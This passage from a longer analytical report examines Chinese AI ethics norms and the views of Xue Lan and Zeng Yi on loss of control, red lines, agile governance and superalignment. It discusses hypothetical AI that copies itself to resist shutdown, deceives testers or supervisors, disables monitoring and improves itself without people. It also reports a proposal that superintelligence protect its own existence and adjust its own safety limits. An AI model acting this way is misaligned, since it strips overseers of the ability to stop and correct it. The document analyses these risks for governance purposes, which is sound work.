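Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the think tank MERICS, told Shen that the Chinese state was thinking seriously about long-term changes "from social alienation to existential risks". That may be true of the state, but the committee did not write about existential risks in the norms, so her early judgement of them seems generous.

### Rights without penalties

Arcesati also spoke of a "heavy-handed model", which fits the crackdown on technology companies better than it fits the norms. CSET notes that the document includes no enforcement method or punishments. The OECD's entry *Ethical Norms for New Generation AI* lists it as active and non-binding. Article 25 brought the text into effect on the day of publication, so AGORA's listing of it as a proposal that China has not yet enacted is misleading.

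In Article 23, the committee gives itself the job of interpreting the norms and guiding their implementation. It has no inspectors and provides no process for receiving complaints. Under Article 24, government departments, companies, universities and associations "may" write more detailed rules. A patient whose hospital would not let her opt out of the triage program could cite the norms, but she would need some other law or rule to make the hospital change its practice. China later made ethics reviews compulsory for some AI work, but did so through separate measures.

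Parts of the norm have close counterparts in later documents. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI in the courts that gives users the right to choose whether to accept help from judicial AI and to withdraw from it at any time. The wording is almost the same as the committee's, but the opinion leaves out the right to suspend the system. It also bars AI from deciding cases in place of a judge, however far the technology advances, which is a firmer rule about the future than anything in the Ethical Norms. The court cites the State Council's 2017 AI plan as a basis for the opinion but does not cite the committee's text, so the similar wording does not prove that the court copied the norms.

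Binding rules for companies cover narrower versions of the first two rights. Since March 2022, services that recommend content by algorithm have had to let users turn off personalised recommendations, according to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). Rules for AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, require providers to let users leave easily and to stop the service promptly when asked, and forbid them from prolonging a conversation to keep a user from leaving. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the fines for serious violations, or for refusing to correct them, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, rising to as much as 200,000 yuan if people's life or health is harmed.

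Under the companion rules, a user can end her own session but cannot pause the service for everyone. The provider must restrict or suspend the service if it discovers major safety risks, and the authorities can order it to stop. This is more workable than giving "humans" the right to suspend any system, though it depends on a company's willingness to interrupt its own business.

### A system that resists being stopped

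The three rights in the norm protect people mainly from other people. If a hospital hides the exit button, a patient can blame the hospital. But if the staff press the stop control and the program keeps running, perhaps because it has copied itself to another computer, their undisputed right to suspend it does not give them the ability to do so.

The norm's strength in such a case comes from its closing demand for constant human control, which does not mention users or services and applies to research and development as well as to products on sale. A laboratory that trained a model it could not stop would therefore violate the norm, even if no customer had ever used the model. But the committee again describes only the result it wants. It does not ask the laboratory to test whether the model obeys a stop command or to limit the model's access to outside computers.

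Li Qiang, a specialist in military law who shares his name with China's premier, wrote a glossary entry on loss of control for Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, *人工智能风险相关术语研究（二）* (2025). He found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI and proposed that control is lost when either a system does not work towards the goals people intended or people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. The committee's rights deal with intervention but offer less help with goals. If the triage program learned to shorten average waiting times by ranking complicated cases too low, it might still stop whenever told to, but nobody would tell it to stop until someone noticed the pattern.

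Li Qiang also suggests borrowing two standards from international law, which courts use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it supports the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. It has "effective control" only if it directly orders the particular acts. By analogy, a hospital would have overall control if it set the rules of the triage program and supervised its work, and effective control only if staff directed each ranking. The committee does not say which kind of control it wants. The difference grows as systems become faster and more independent, because people cannot approve each of thousands of actions an hour.

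Some Chinese ethicists now argue that the usual approach is inadequate for very advanced AI. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, that ethical principles lack binding force and that people who regard AI as just a tool often overlook its distinctive risks. They propose that a system suspend itself when it meets an ethical conflict it cannot resolve, such as one between saving a life and protecting privacy. A committee of philosophers, lawyers and AI scientists would then decide, with input from the public. This would remove one weakness of the 2021 norm, under which a person has to notice a problem before anyone can stop the system. But if a system resisted being stopped, the proposal would work only if the system could not disable or deceive its monitoring software.

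## Xue Lan on loss of control, agile governance and general AI

Speaking for himself, Xue Lan has gone further than the committee did in either of its texts. In July 2026 he told the Party newspaper People's Daily that loss of control was the most concerning kind of AI risk. He also said that AI must not reach the stage where it improves itself without human engineers.

As a policy scholar, Xue talks mostly about institutions. He discusses how fast officials should write rules, how they should treat companies and how a society absorbs a new technology.

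Xue's concern about extreme risks first appeared in documents he signed with foreign scientists from 2023 onwards. In 2026 he gave his own views on the dangers of AI in a discussion with a US senator, in a Party newspaper and on a provincial broadcaster's news app.

### Statements signed with foreign scientists

Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues released the first version of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in October 2023, and the journal Science published the final version in May 2024. The first three authors have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Xue and Gao Qiqi, another committee member, were among the 25 authors. The paper covers large-scale social harms, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems. It recommends that governments be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable systems,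 and to halt it if worrying abilities appear.

The other documents come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists draft a common statement. Yao, Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University convened the first meeting. The signatures in the table come from two versions of the organisers' page. Those for the first three meetings are from *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and those for the Shanghai meeting are from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

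| Document | Committee members who signed | What the signatories wanted |
|---|---|---|
| *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, 2023–24 | Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, as co-authors | More safety research, and governments able to license or halt the development of very capable systems |
| Oxford dialogue, October 2023 | Zeng Yi | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing dialogue, March 2024 | Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Huang Tiejun | Red lines that AI development must not cross |
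| Venice dialogue, September 2024 | Xue Lan and Zeng Yi | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees for advanced systems, and research on verification |
| Shanghai dialogue, July 2025 | Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi | Compulsory safety evaluations, and red lines that an international body helps to verify |
| London dialogue, April 2026 | None named in Tsinghua's reports | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

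Committee member Zhou Bowen attended the Shanghai meeting as director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory but is not listed as a signatory. Neither Yin Qi nor Li Renhan signed any of the first four statements or co-wrote the paper. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang among the London signatories, but no committee members.

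The Beijing statement of March 2024 is the most specific one Xue has signed on loss of control. Its signatories wanted to prohibit the development of systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. They also wanted to prohibit systems that enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The committee had not drawn any such red lines in 2019 or 2021. According to the organisers, senior Chinese officials who met the scientists the next day "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, but no official is on record as accepting the red lines.

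By July 2025 the concern had extended from future AI systems to existing ones. The Shanghai signatories wrote that some had shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them.

Xue also appears to have backed a much stronger demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, released a statement calling for this in October 2025. The signatories wanted the prohibition to last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support, according to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Six months later, on a panel with Xue, Zeng named himself, Xue and the institute's founder, Max Tegmark, as supporters of the statement. Zeng's remark is good evidence but second-hand, and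 Xue did not mention the prohibition in his own remarks that day.

Zeng has signed more of these appeals than Xue. Those he signed include the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). He also supplied a supporting quotation for the AI Red Lines campaign.

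Joint statements are limited evidence of what any one signatory thinks. Dozens of people negotiate the text, and someone may sign because he agrees with most of it or values cooperation with the others. But Xue was willing to sign warnings about loss of control, in China as well as abroad, more than two years before he ranked it first among the risks.

### The Capitol Hill panel

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont invited Xue and Zeng to a public discussion of AI as a threat to humanity's survival, which they joined online. The panel began on the evening of 29 April 2026 in Washington, which was 7 a.m. on 30 April in China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Chinese accounts therefore give the later date. The other speakers were Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David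 Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who had co-written the 2024 paper with Xue.

Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reports that by holding the event, Sanders was breaking with a view, common in both American parties, that AI is a race against China. The Washington Post published an editorial against cooperation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* quotes both reactions and includes a transcript of the event.

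Sanders first asked whether people such as Geoffrey Hinton exaggerate when they put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. According to the transcript, only Tegmark, Zeng and Krueger answered. Sanders then asked Xue a different question, whether countries had come together effectively to address the threat, and Xue gave no view on the odds of extinction. Broadband Breakfast nevertheless reported that all four panellists thought such warnings were not overstated.

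He replied that countries were trying, but "not enough and not very effective". He gave three reasons:

- People cannot foresee all the risks of AI.
- The technology changes much faster than the rules, which scholars of regulation call the pacing problem.
- Geopolitics makes it hard for the leading AI countries to design safeguards together.

Sanders reminded Xue that he had once called geopolitical rivalry "the big elephant in the room". Xue answered that the story of a race between the United States and China was inaccurate, because a disruptive innovation could put companies from other countries in the lead. He described a worldwide contest to build models that are both capable and safe. He suggested that the two governments start with safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols, since "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". He also wanted them to help poorer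 countries gain access to AI.

### Agile governance

In 2019 the committee made agile governance the last of its eight principles. Xue explained it in three parts when Sanders asked him in Washington what China was doing about the risks of AI.

The first concerns speed. Regulation is always slower than technology, so officials should act quickly instead of trying to be accurate and comprehensive, accept that a rule will have some gaps, and fix them later. The second concerns companies. Government and industry should stop playing "cat and mouse" and work together to identify and address risks. The third concerns penalties. Officials should refrain from heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public interest.

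The two published versions of his remarks differ on the third part. In *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), published by Xue's own institute, Tsinghua I-AIIG, he wants to avoid heavy punishment "when nudge may work". A nudge is a mild measure, such as a warning or guidance, that steers a company without forcing it. In Pekingnology's transcript he wants to avoid heavy punishment "when it may not work", which rules out useless punishment but doesn't express a preference for milder measures when they are enough. The phrases sound alike, so one transcriber may have misheard. He probably meant the institute's version, which makes better sense as part of a theory of regulation.

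The institute's version also looks edited. In the independent transcript, Xue describes AI as a change that people must learn to "cope with", but the institute's version has "embrace". It also leaves out his remark that he and Zeng worked together on the committee that wrote China's governance principles. These differences don't change his argument, but the Tsinghua version is slightly more optimistic and gives the committee less credit.

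Suppose criminals use a new program to imitate people's voices and ask their relatives for money. Under a slower approach, officials might spend two years on a law covering every kind of synthetic sound. Under agile governance, they would meet the developers within weeks and issue a short provisional rule, perhaps requiring an audible label. A company that missed the deadline would first get a warning. If it knowingly sold the program to fraudsters, the danger would be clear enough to justify a heavy penalty. After a few months, officials would revise the rule to cover tricks the first version had missed.

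Xue used a second term, adaptive governance, for the way China has built up its rules. He said the country had learned by doing rather than trying to create a complete system "in a single stroke". China began with the committee's principles. Laws on personal information, data security and cybersecurity then provided a legal framework, and officials added regulations for particular technologies, such as the interim measures for generative AI services that followed the arrival of large language models. Chinese AI companies have also signed voluntary safety commitments, which Xue said he had helped to organise at a conference in Shanghai in 2025.

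In Xue's account, the committee's principles are the first layer of a system whose later layers have legal force. That order is plausible, but it does not show that the principles shaped the laws, and Xue was describing his own committee's work. He admitted that the system "still has weaknesses and problems" and, when asked about children and social media, said that governance always has to play catch-up.

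The case for agile governance is strongest when mistakes are small and officials can see them. A bad labelling rule, for example, does limited harm, and complaints soon reveal the problem. Cooperation with companies gives officials information they could not easily get themselves, because developers know their models best, but it also makes officials dependent on what companies choose to tell them. Mild penalties make this worse, because a company that expects only a warning has less reason to report its own dangerous results.

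### The most concerning risk

Xue gave his clearest statement on loss of control at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, in an interview that People's Daily published at the end of July. Pekingnology translated it into English. He divided the risks of AI into three kinds:

1. **Misuse.** People use AI maliciously or in ways they should not.
2. **Loss of control.** Xue called this "the most concerning one".
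3. **Systemic risk.** AI affects different parts of society.

These are nearly the same categories as in Xue's 2024 paper with Bengio and Hinton, so the classification is not unique to China. Xue said the first two kinds of risk had already begun to emerge, while the third was only starting to appear because society had not yet adopted AI on a truly large scale. He gave no examples of loss of control and no estimate of its probability.

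Xue argued that preparation was essential because experience with older technologies would not solve the new problems. Societies once had several decades or even a century to adapt to an invention, he said, but now a technology can arrive "like a tsunami". His argument for preparing in advance is a stronger claim than the case for agile governance, in which officials respond quickly to problems they have noticed.

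Later in the conversation, Xue rejected the idea that AI might become humanity's master. He said people now often describe the relationship as a partnership in which humans are not the masters either. The interviewer, Yang Qiaochu, pointed out that a partnership would recognise AI as an agent in its own right, although people might still need to control it. Xue agreed that this was a likely point of contention and said that, in his view, humanity "must retain ultimate control". He did not explain how AI could be a partner while remaining under ultimate human control. He may have meant that people and AI would share the work but only people could overrule the other side.

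He then mentioned a growing concern that the most advanced models might already have entered a dangerous phase, and said that more people in the industry were asking whether to pause. Yang asked whether a pause could work. Xue did not answer directly. He described a cycle in which AI keeps improving itself without any human engineers, so that nobody could know how capable the model might finally become. He said that stage "must be avoided".

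The process he fears could begin with ordinary automation. A company might use a model to write code for the next model, then to choose the experiments and finally to judge the results. At each step people do less, and the new model can do more of the work on its successor. Even if every version passed a safety test, the engineers might not understand how it had changed or notice that the test was out of date. In 2024, Xue and the other Beijing signatories already wanted to ban systems that improve themselves autonomously, so his 2026 warning was not a new position. He did not say how much human involvement would be enough.

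Xue also used "control" in a broader sense. He said that people must never delegate value judgements to AI, and he worried about "cognitive offloading", or handing their thinking over to machines. Someone who lets a chatbot make all her decisions has lost some control of her life, even if the chatbot stops whenever she tells it to. Xue was more optimistic about this problem, since people who master the tools need not lose their curiosity and creativity if they keep using them.

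The interview is harder to weigh as evidence because it appeared days after Xi Jinping spoke at the same conference on 17 July. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* describes the speech as Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. The speech may have made it easier for Xue to stress the subject in a Party newspaper, and he praised Xi's foresight in the interview. But Xue had signed the Beijing red lines more than two years earlier, so he was not simply following Xi.

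### AGI and the history of the car

Another text by Xue, published at almost the same time, has a very different emphasis. In this lecture to a conference on the digital economy, Xue discusses how society can make good use of AI. Another Tsinghua institute published the lecture on 30 July, and Xue revised the translation in Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance*.

Xue criticized technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that society has to follow. He noted that some people predict AGI within two or three years and treat trillions of dollars in economic growth as the inevitable result. He argued that such claims rest on the assumption that better models will automatically bring greater social benefits. His main objection was to the inference that a powerful model will transform the economy. He did not say that AGI was impossible or predict a date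 himself.

Xue's evidence is the gap between what AI can do and what organisations have done with it. Reports suggested several years ago that AI could read medical images more accurately than doctors, but hospitals still have to decide who takes responsibility when a patient's life is at stake. During a research visit, officials in California told him that self-driving technology was ready for long-distance trucking, where the roads are simple and tired drivers cause accidents. They did not expect rapid adoption, because the drivers' unions strongly opposed it. Xue also cited consulting firms' findings that many companies had earned much less from AI than they had hoped.

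He compared AI with the car, whose history he divided into three phases. For the first decade or two after Karl Benz built his prototype, cars were toys and status symbols for the rich. From about 1910 to 1945, Ford cut the price of a car from $850 to $300 and governments built roads. Petrol stations, insurance, driving licences and traffic lights followed. After the Second World War, cars reshaped society, as American families moved to the suburbs and the need for imported oil changed international politics. He likened today's large language models to early car engines.

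In Xue's view, AI lacks three types of roads and traffic rules. The first is physical infrastructure, including chips, data centres, networks and electricity. The second is institutions, which have to settle who owns data, who is liable when a system fails and how auditors can certify it. The third is organisations and culture, which have to change because a company that simply inserts AI into its old routines will gain little. He wanted people to keep the final authority when they share work with intelligent systems.

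Xue wants institutions to turn values such as fairness, transparency and explainability into technical requirements that officials can measure and enforce, "rather than slogans that exist only at the level of principle". The committee's 2019 principles contain these values but no means of measuring or enforcing them. He did not criticise the principles, but he evidently sees such statements as a beginning.

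The comparison with cars fits most of the lecture's examples. A hospital cannot benefit from a diagnostic program until it has resolved liability, just as drivers could not travel far without roads. The comparison is less helpful for loss of control. A model that improves itself could become dangerous inside a laboratory before any hospital or trucking company had adopted it, whereas an early engine in a workshop could not design a better engine and posed little danger to people outside. Countries also developed traffic rules over decades, partly by learning from accidents, and Xue told People's Daily that they would not have so much time with AI.

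### Safety tests and risk warnings

Xue discussed what governments could do together in *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* (2026) ("The current state and opportunities of global AI governance"), an article published on 8 October on the news app of Shandong's state broadcaster. He wrote that the debate had moved from whether to govern AI to who defines the rules and how to carry them out.

Xue used safety testing as one of his main examples of what had gone wrong. Countries assess the risks of advanced models with different methods, minimum standards and test specifications, so one country cannot easily check another's conclusion about the same model. Xue added that national safety institutes were dividing along political lines and that controls on technology were disrupting joint research. He cited Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, which had found large numbers of software security flaws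 by itself. He wrote that such models made the lack of common tests a question of survival, not an academic one.

Xue therefore proposed that countries work towards mutual recognition of safety tests (安全评测互认). For example, a laboratory in one country might test whether a model can help someone attack a power grid, and authorities elsewhere would accept the result without repeating the whole test. They would first have to agree on what to measure, how hard the tester should try to bring out the dangerous ability, and which version of the model the result covers. They would also need a way to check that the laboratory was honest. Xue thought the subject had the broadest international agreement and was politically manageable, and he suggested it as an early task for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had launched in Shanghai in July with 29 founding members.

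Mutual recognition would make test results comparable, but it would not improve a weak test. Xue and the other Shanghai signatories of 2025 had warned about AI that deceives its developers. If one laboratory missed a dangerous ability because a model behaved deceptively during testing, every country that accepted the result would share the mistake. Repeating some tests independently would still be useful, though it would reduce the savings from mutual recognition.

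The other idea is for the United States and China to notify each other about the risks of frontier models, the most advanced ones. Xue wrote that such a mechanism looked likely to be a priority in the first round of official talks. He called it technical and non-political and thought it could create the most basic strategic trust. He was partly forecasting the agenda and partly making a recommendation, so it would be wrong to credit the whole idea to him. He did not specify what a government would have to report, how soon, or how much detail it would give about a private company's model, and the usefulness of the notices would depend on those choices. A warning that a model can break into a common operating system helps the other side prepare its defences, but it may also reveal where to look for the weakness.

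Xue suggested that the new organisation's first working groups deal with the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control. His basic principle for their work was that AI must always remain under human control. The committee had ended its 2021 norm on control with the same phrase but, unlike Xue, had not named a body that could do the work. Xue also asked how one body's results would become rules for another, for example how the United Nations would recognise a test standard from the International Organization for Standardization. He warned that without an answer, adding more bodies would only increase the confusion.

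In line with agile governance, the article ends by advising countries to turn the agreement they already have into working mechanisms that they can verify and extend, rather than look for a perfect plan.

### How well the positions fit together

Xue's lecture and interview are compatible, although a reader of only the lecture might think he regards worries about very advanced AI as a distraction from hospitals and trucks, and a reader of only the interview might expect him to support an immediate halt. The lecture is mainly about how AI becomes useful, and the interview is partly about how it becomes dangerous. His remarks on timing support this reading. If loss of control has begun to emerge before large-scale adoption, the danger does not depend on adoption. It also does not depend on AGI arriving in two or three years, since a narrower system that writes software could take over much of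 the work of improving itself.

Agile governance is harder to reconcile with his fear of loss of control. The method relies on correcting mistakes, but Xue and his co-authors described loss of control as possibly irreversible. His exception for clear danger only partly helps, because it allows officials to punish a company severely, and a penalty after a disaster would be too late. The danger also may not become clear until nobody can stop it. The first reason Xue gave Sanders for the weakness of global governance was that people cannot foresee all the risks.

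The red lines he signed in Beijing would address the problem, because they forbid certain abilities in advance. He could consistently favour provisional rules and mild penalties for most AI and strict prohibitions for a few dangerous abilities. The 2024 paper similarly proposes that governments be ready to halt development. But in Washington, Xue described agile governance without including red lines or licences, and none of his 2026 statements explains where the mild approach should end.

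His position on stopping AI development is also incomplete. By Zeng's account he backed a prohibition on superintelligence, but three months after the panel he avoided the question of a pause. In October he cited Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for a pause by leading companies as evidence of international concern, but did not endorse it. Opposing superintelligence is consistent with allowing other AI research to continue. He may also have been careful because he was speaking to a Party newspaper in a country whose government strongly promotes AI.

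Xue's statements about the United States varied most obviously with his audience. In Washington he called the race an inaccurate narrative and spoke of common interests. In People's Daily he saw little reason to expect more American leadership in global governance. By October he was accusing technologically leading countries of using the language of governance to disguise a technological blockade, and presented China's proposals as the answer. In the lecture, too, he described better institutions and public trust as a source of advantage in long-term competition. But he still recommended cooperation with the United States on safety when writing for Chinese readers, which suggests that the proposal was more than politeness towards his American hosts.

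Xue's views on human control changed less from one audience to another. He signed the red lines with foreign scientists, defended ultimate human control in the Party's newspaper and put loss of control on a proposed international agenda. He has not offered a threshold at which a company must stop. The London signatories of April 2026 proposed one kind of threshold for cyberattacks. According to the text published by Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, they wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of ability, backed by a legal agreement, that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. A similar threshold for self-improvement would have to be based on how much of the work on a new model people still do and understand.

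## Zeng Yi and Huang Tiejun on superintelligence and long-term risk

While Xue Lan mostly discusses institutions, two scientists on the committee, Zeng Yi and Huang Tiejun, have written about what an AI more capable than people might do and whether anyone could still stop it. Both study brain-inspired AI, which borrows its design from animal and human brains. Zeng wants nobody to build a superintelligence until scientists know how to make it safe. Huang thinks nobody can halt the development of intelligence and prefers to work on stronger defences.

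### Zeng's institutes in Beijing

Zeng leads several organisations that work on the subject. RAI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists him as founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, founding director of the Center for Long-term AI, and director of the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025), a Singapore government page, still described him as a committee member in April 2025. By July 2026 he also held a chair at Renmin University's school of AI.

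The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance says it works on urgent problems as well as "strategic" research into long-term risks, and that it aims to contribute to national strategy. This description accompanies *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025), the founding statement of the international research network AIR Net. Zeng chairs the network with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, and Xue sits on its advisory committee. The members want researchers to explore several routes to AI, regardless of which gives the best short-term results. This matters to Zeng because he thinks today's language models are the wrong starting point for a safe superintelligence.

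### Two ways to lose control

In 2023 Zeng spoke at the United Nations Security Council's first meeting on AI. He warned that AI could replace humanity and cause its extinction in both the short term and the long term. He said the long-term danger was that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", as quoted by MIRI. He thought finding such reasons might take decades.

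He repeated the warning almost word for word at the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026, according to the Chinese news report *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (观察者网, 2026). He said the short-term danger exists because people have not yet found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses.

The long-term danger therefore comes from a machine that is more capable than people and indifferent to them, while the short-term danger comes from people trusting a much weaker machine too far. At the Washington panel in April 2026, which he joined online from China, Zeng said that misunderstanding current AI could cause a catastrophe even without superintelligence, according to Pekingnology's transcript. He described today's systems as powerful information processors with no real understanding, and complained that companies encourage the public to think otherwise. A journalist had once told him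 they did not believe his claim that AI has no emotions.

Zeng said AI could become independent of human control if people hand over decisions to it or fail to notice when and how they should intervene. With early language models, a person read the output and decided what to do with it, but newer systems process information so fast that the person may not spot a danger in time. His clearest example of a decision that people should never hand over is the use of nuclear weapons, which he had also raised at the Security Council. He has been less clear about how AI's exploitation of human weaknesses would lead to extinction, as opposed to fraud, manipulation or war.

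Zeng told the panel that he supports a prohibition on superintelligence because there is no scientific evidence that it can be kept safe enough and no practical method for doing so. He added that he opposed the way companies currently design powerful AI, not powerful AI itself. On 9 January 2026 the Party newspaper People's Daily published its interview with him under a headline about why the world was paying attention to "super AI". China Daily titled its English excerpts "Better slow than sorry" and added that the views were not necessarily its own.

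### Can anyone prove that an AI is safe?

Zeng told the Washington panel that a completely safe AI may be impossible, basing this on mathematics. In the 1920s David Hilbert sought a foundation for mathematics that was consistent (free of contradictions), complete (able to settle every statement) and decidable (with a mechanical method for telling which statements follow). Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of rules that covers ordinary arithmetic can be complete. Alan Turing showed that no single method can tell, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. Zeng concluded that a mathematical proof of total safety may be impossible, so people should make AI as safe as they can before developing it further.

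The theorems support only the weaker claim that no single test can correctly sort all possible programs into safe and unsafe ones. An engineer may still be able to prove something about a particular program, and can refuse to run any program without such a proof. The greater difficulty is probably defining "safe for people" precisely enough to prove anything about it, since the definition would have to cover everything a system might do in the world.

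In Beijing that July, Zeng dropped the "may" and said that people could never build such an AI. In the Chinese report, he rules out a "mathematically possibly safe" (数学上可能安全) AI, where "possibly" is probably a mistranslation of "provably". He concluded that people should never use AI to make decisions for them. He also said that AI should assist people as a tool, so he was most likely objecting to handing over the final decision, rather than to uses such as a doctor consulting a program about a scan.

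If total safety is impossible, supporters of a prohibition have to decide how much safety would justify lifting it. Zeng did not suggest a level on either occasion.

### Superalignment

Aligning an AI system means making it pursue what people intend and value. Superalignment means doing this for a system much more intelligent than its supervisors. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) set out how they would attempt superalignment. The paper describes a research programme and reports no experiments of its own.

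They begin with the weakness of current methods. Developers commonly ask people to rate a model's answers and then train the model to give the kind people prefer. This fails if the raters cannot judge the answers. For example, an engineer who cannot understand a superintelligence's design for a power station cannot tell whether it contains a hidden danger.

One proposed solution is to let a weaker AI help supervise a stronger one. In an earlier experiment, researchers supervised GPT-4 with a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2, and GPT-4 still recovered much of its ability. Zeng and colleagues question this approach because a strong model may learn to deceive a supervisor that cannot detect the deception. They also note that a superintelligence, unlike GPT-4, might resist supervision or see no reason to remain a "learner".

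Their own plan combines external oversight with intrinsic alignment. Under external oversight, people would make the final decision, and automated tools would test a system's values, find the cause of any conflict with human values and help correct it. The safeguards would change as the system grew more capable. Intrinsic alignment would give the system its own reasons to avoid harm.

Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel, shows why both are needed. An AI with this ability could understand a vague request and notice that someone was in distress, but it could also work out which lie a person would believe. The team therefore wants empathy to guide the ability, and fixed limits and human supervision in case empathy fails.

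### A machine with a self

Zeng likes to explain the philosophical case for intrinsic alignment through Wang Yangming, a sixteenth-century Chinese philosopher. In his account, an AI has neither good nor evil in it before training, human data put in both, and developers then use feedback to teach it the difference. But the team argues that knowing the difference requires understanding, understanding requires thinking, and only something with a sense of self can think. For the last step they rely on Descartes's "I think, therefore I am".

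They take a second argument from biology. In mammals, morality began with parents' care for their young and gradually extended to mates, relatives and larger groups. Fear of separation and pleasure in others' approval supported it. The researchers want to reproduce this development in a machine, roughly in the following order:

1. The system perceives its own body, gathers experience, and learns what it can do and how its actions affect others.
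2. It distinguishes itself from others and infers what they think.
3. It shares their feelings by drawing on its own experience.
4. It develops moral intuitions, and later moral reasoning.

They compare the process to raising a child and want developers to start while AI is still controllable. As early evidence, they cite two studies by members of the same group in which artificial agents put others' interests above their own in dilemmas. The results are encouraging for agents that researchers can still supervise, but they do not show that the same motives would survive as a system became far more intelligent and began to change itself.

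Each step of the philosophical argument can also be disputed. A chess program finds good moves without a sense of self, so a machine might recognise harm without one. A sense of self could also create new dangers, because a system that cares about itself may not want to be switched off. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, a founder of AI research in China, has speculated that fully aligning a language model with people would require self-awareness, but considers this unnecessary. He has also warned of catastrophic consequences if AI develops "subjective consciousness", according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three Chinese researchers.

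Other scholars view the general aim more favourably. In *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, Yang Qingfeng (2025) compares four scientific responses to superintelligence and judges that superalignment has a solid logical foundation. This judgement concerns the goal and does not settle whether a machine needs a self to reach it.

### Should people change too?

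The most unusual part of Zeng's theory is "co-alignment", the idea that people and machines should develop shared values together. He and his colleagues see no logical reason for a superintelligence to keep conventional human values, and they expect it to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. Their draft principles for people include respect for life, empathy and respect for AI's privacy. Those for AGI and superintelligence include altruism, safety, constraint mechanisms and protection of the AI's own existence.

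In Washington, Bernie Sanders read out Zeng's written remark that a superintelligence may one day see people as people see ants. Zeng had also asked why it should be kind to people if they are not kind to other forms of life. Another panellist, David Krueger, had used people's treatment of animals to illustrate a bad outcome. Zeng "respectfully" disagreed with such a negative picture. He argued that people could still become more humane, treat animals better and teach a "super altruistic" AI by example.

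The argument depends on a superintelligence learning from people's kindness to animals, though that kindness may be desirable for its own sake. An AI could know everything about human kindness and still be indifferent to it, as a historian can understand a religion without believing in it. The 2025 paper concedes that nothing would guarantee harmony, and that the whole effort would fail if either people or AI failed.

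The plan is also hard to combine with firm human control. Zeng and colleagues want people to have the final say, but they also want AI to adjust its own safety boundaries as human values change. If the AI judges which values have changed and how its boundaries should change in response, it gains some power over the limits meant to restrain it. External oversight could prevent this only if people understood the adjustments and could reverse them.

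### Ninety-four kinds of threat

Zeng's institute has also tried to measure the dangers of current AI. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) presents a benchmark, a common set of tests for comparing models. The researchers wanted a broader system than those already available:

- AILuminate and AIR-Bench 2024 use large collections of prompts written to provoke harmful or unethical answers.
- The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index assesses how well seven companies manage risk, so its subject is the developers more than their models.
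- The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between systems.

Zeng told the Washington panel that the new benchmark distinguishes 94 classes of threat. His team looked for a counterpart to each in human society and found one every time. He concluded that AI is a "mirror" because it learns bad behaviour from human data and returns it to society. He predicted that AI would eventually be able to reproduce all the unsafe behaviour people are capable of, and he wanted researchers to deal with the evil in the data before superintelligence arrives.

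A longer list helps testers notice gaps, but a benchmark with 94 classes is no more reliable than one with seven if the individual tests are weak. The mirror theory depends on how loosely one compares AI with people. Deception and collusion have obvious human counterparts, but self-replication has only a distant one, since people cannot rapidly copy themselves. In the 2025 paper, Zeng and his co-authors also describe a superintelligence that keeps improving itself faster than people can follow. Cleaning up human data would not remove that risk, because people have never behaved that way.

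### Huang and the evolution of intelligence

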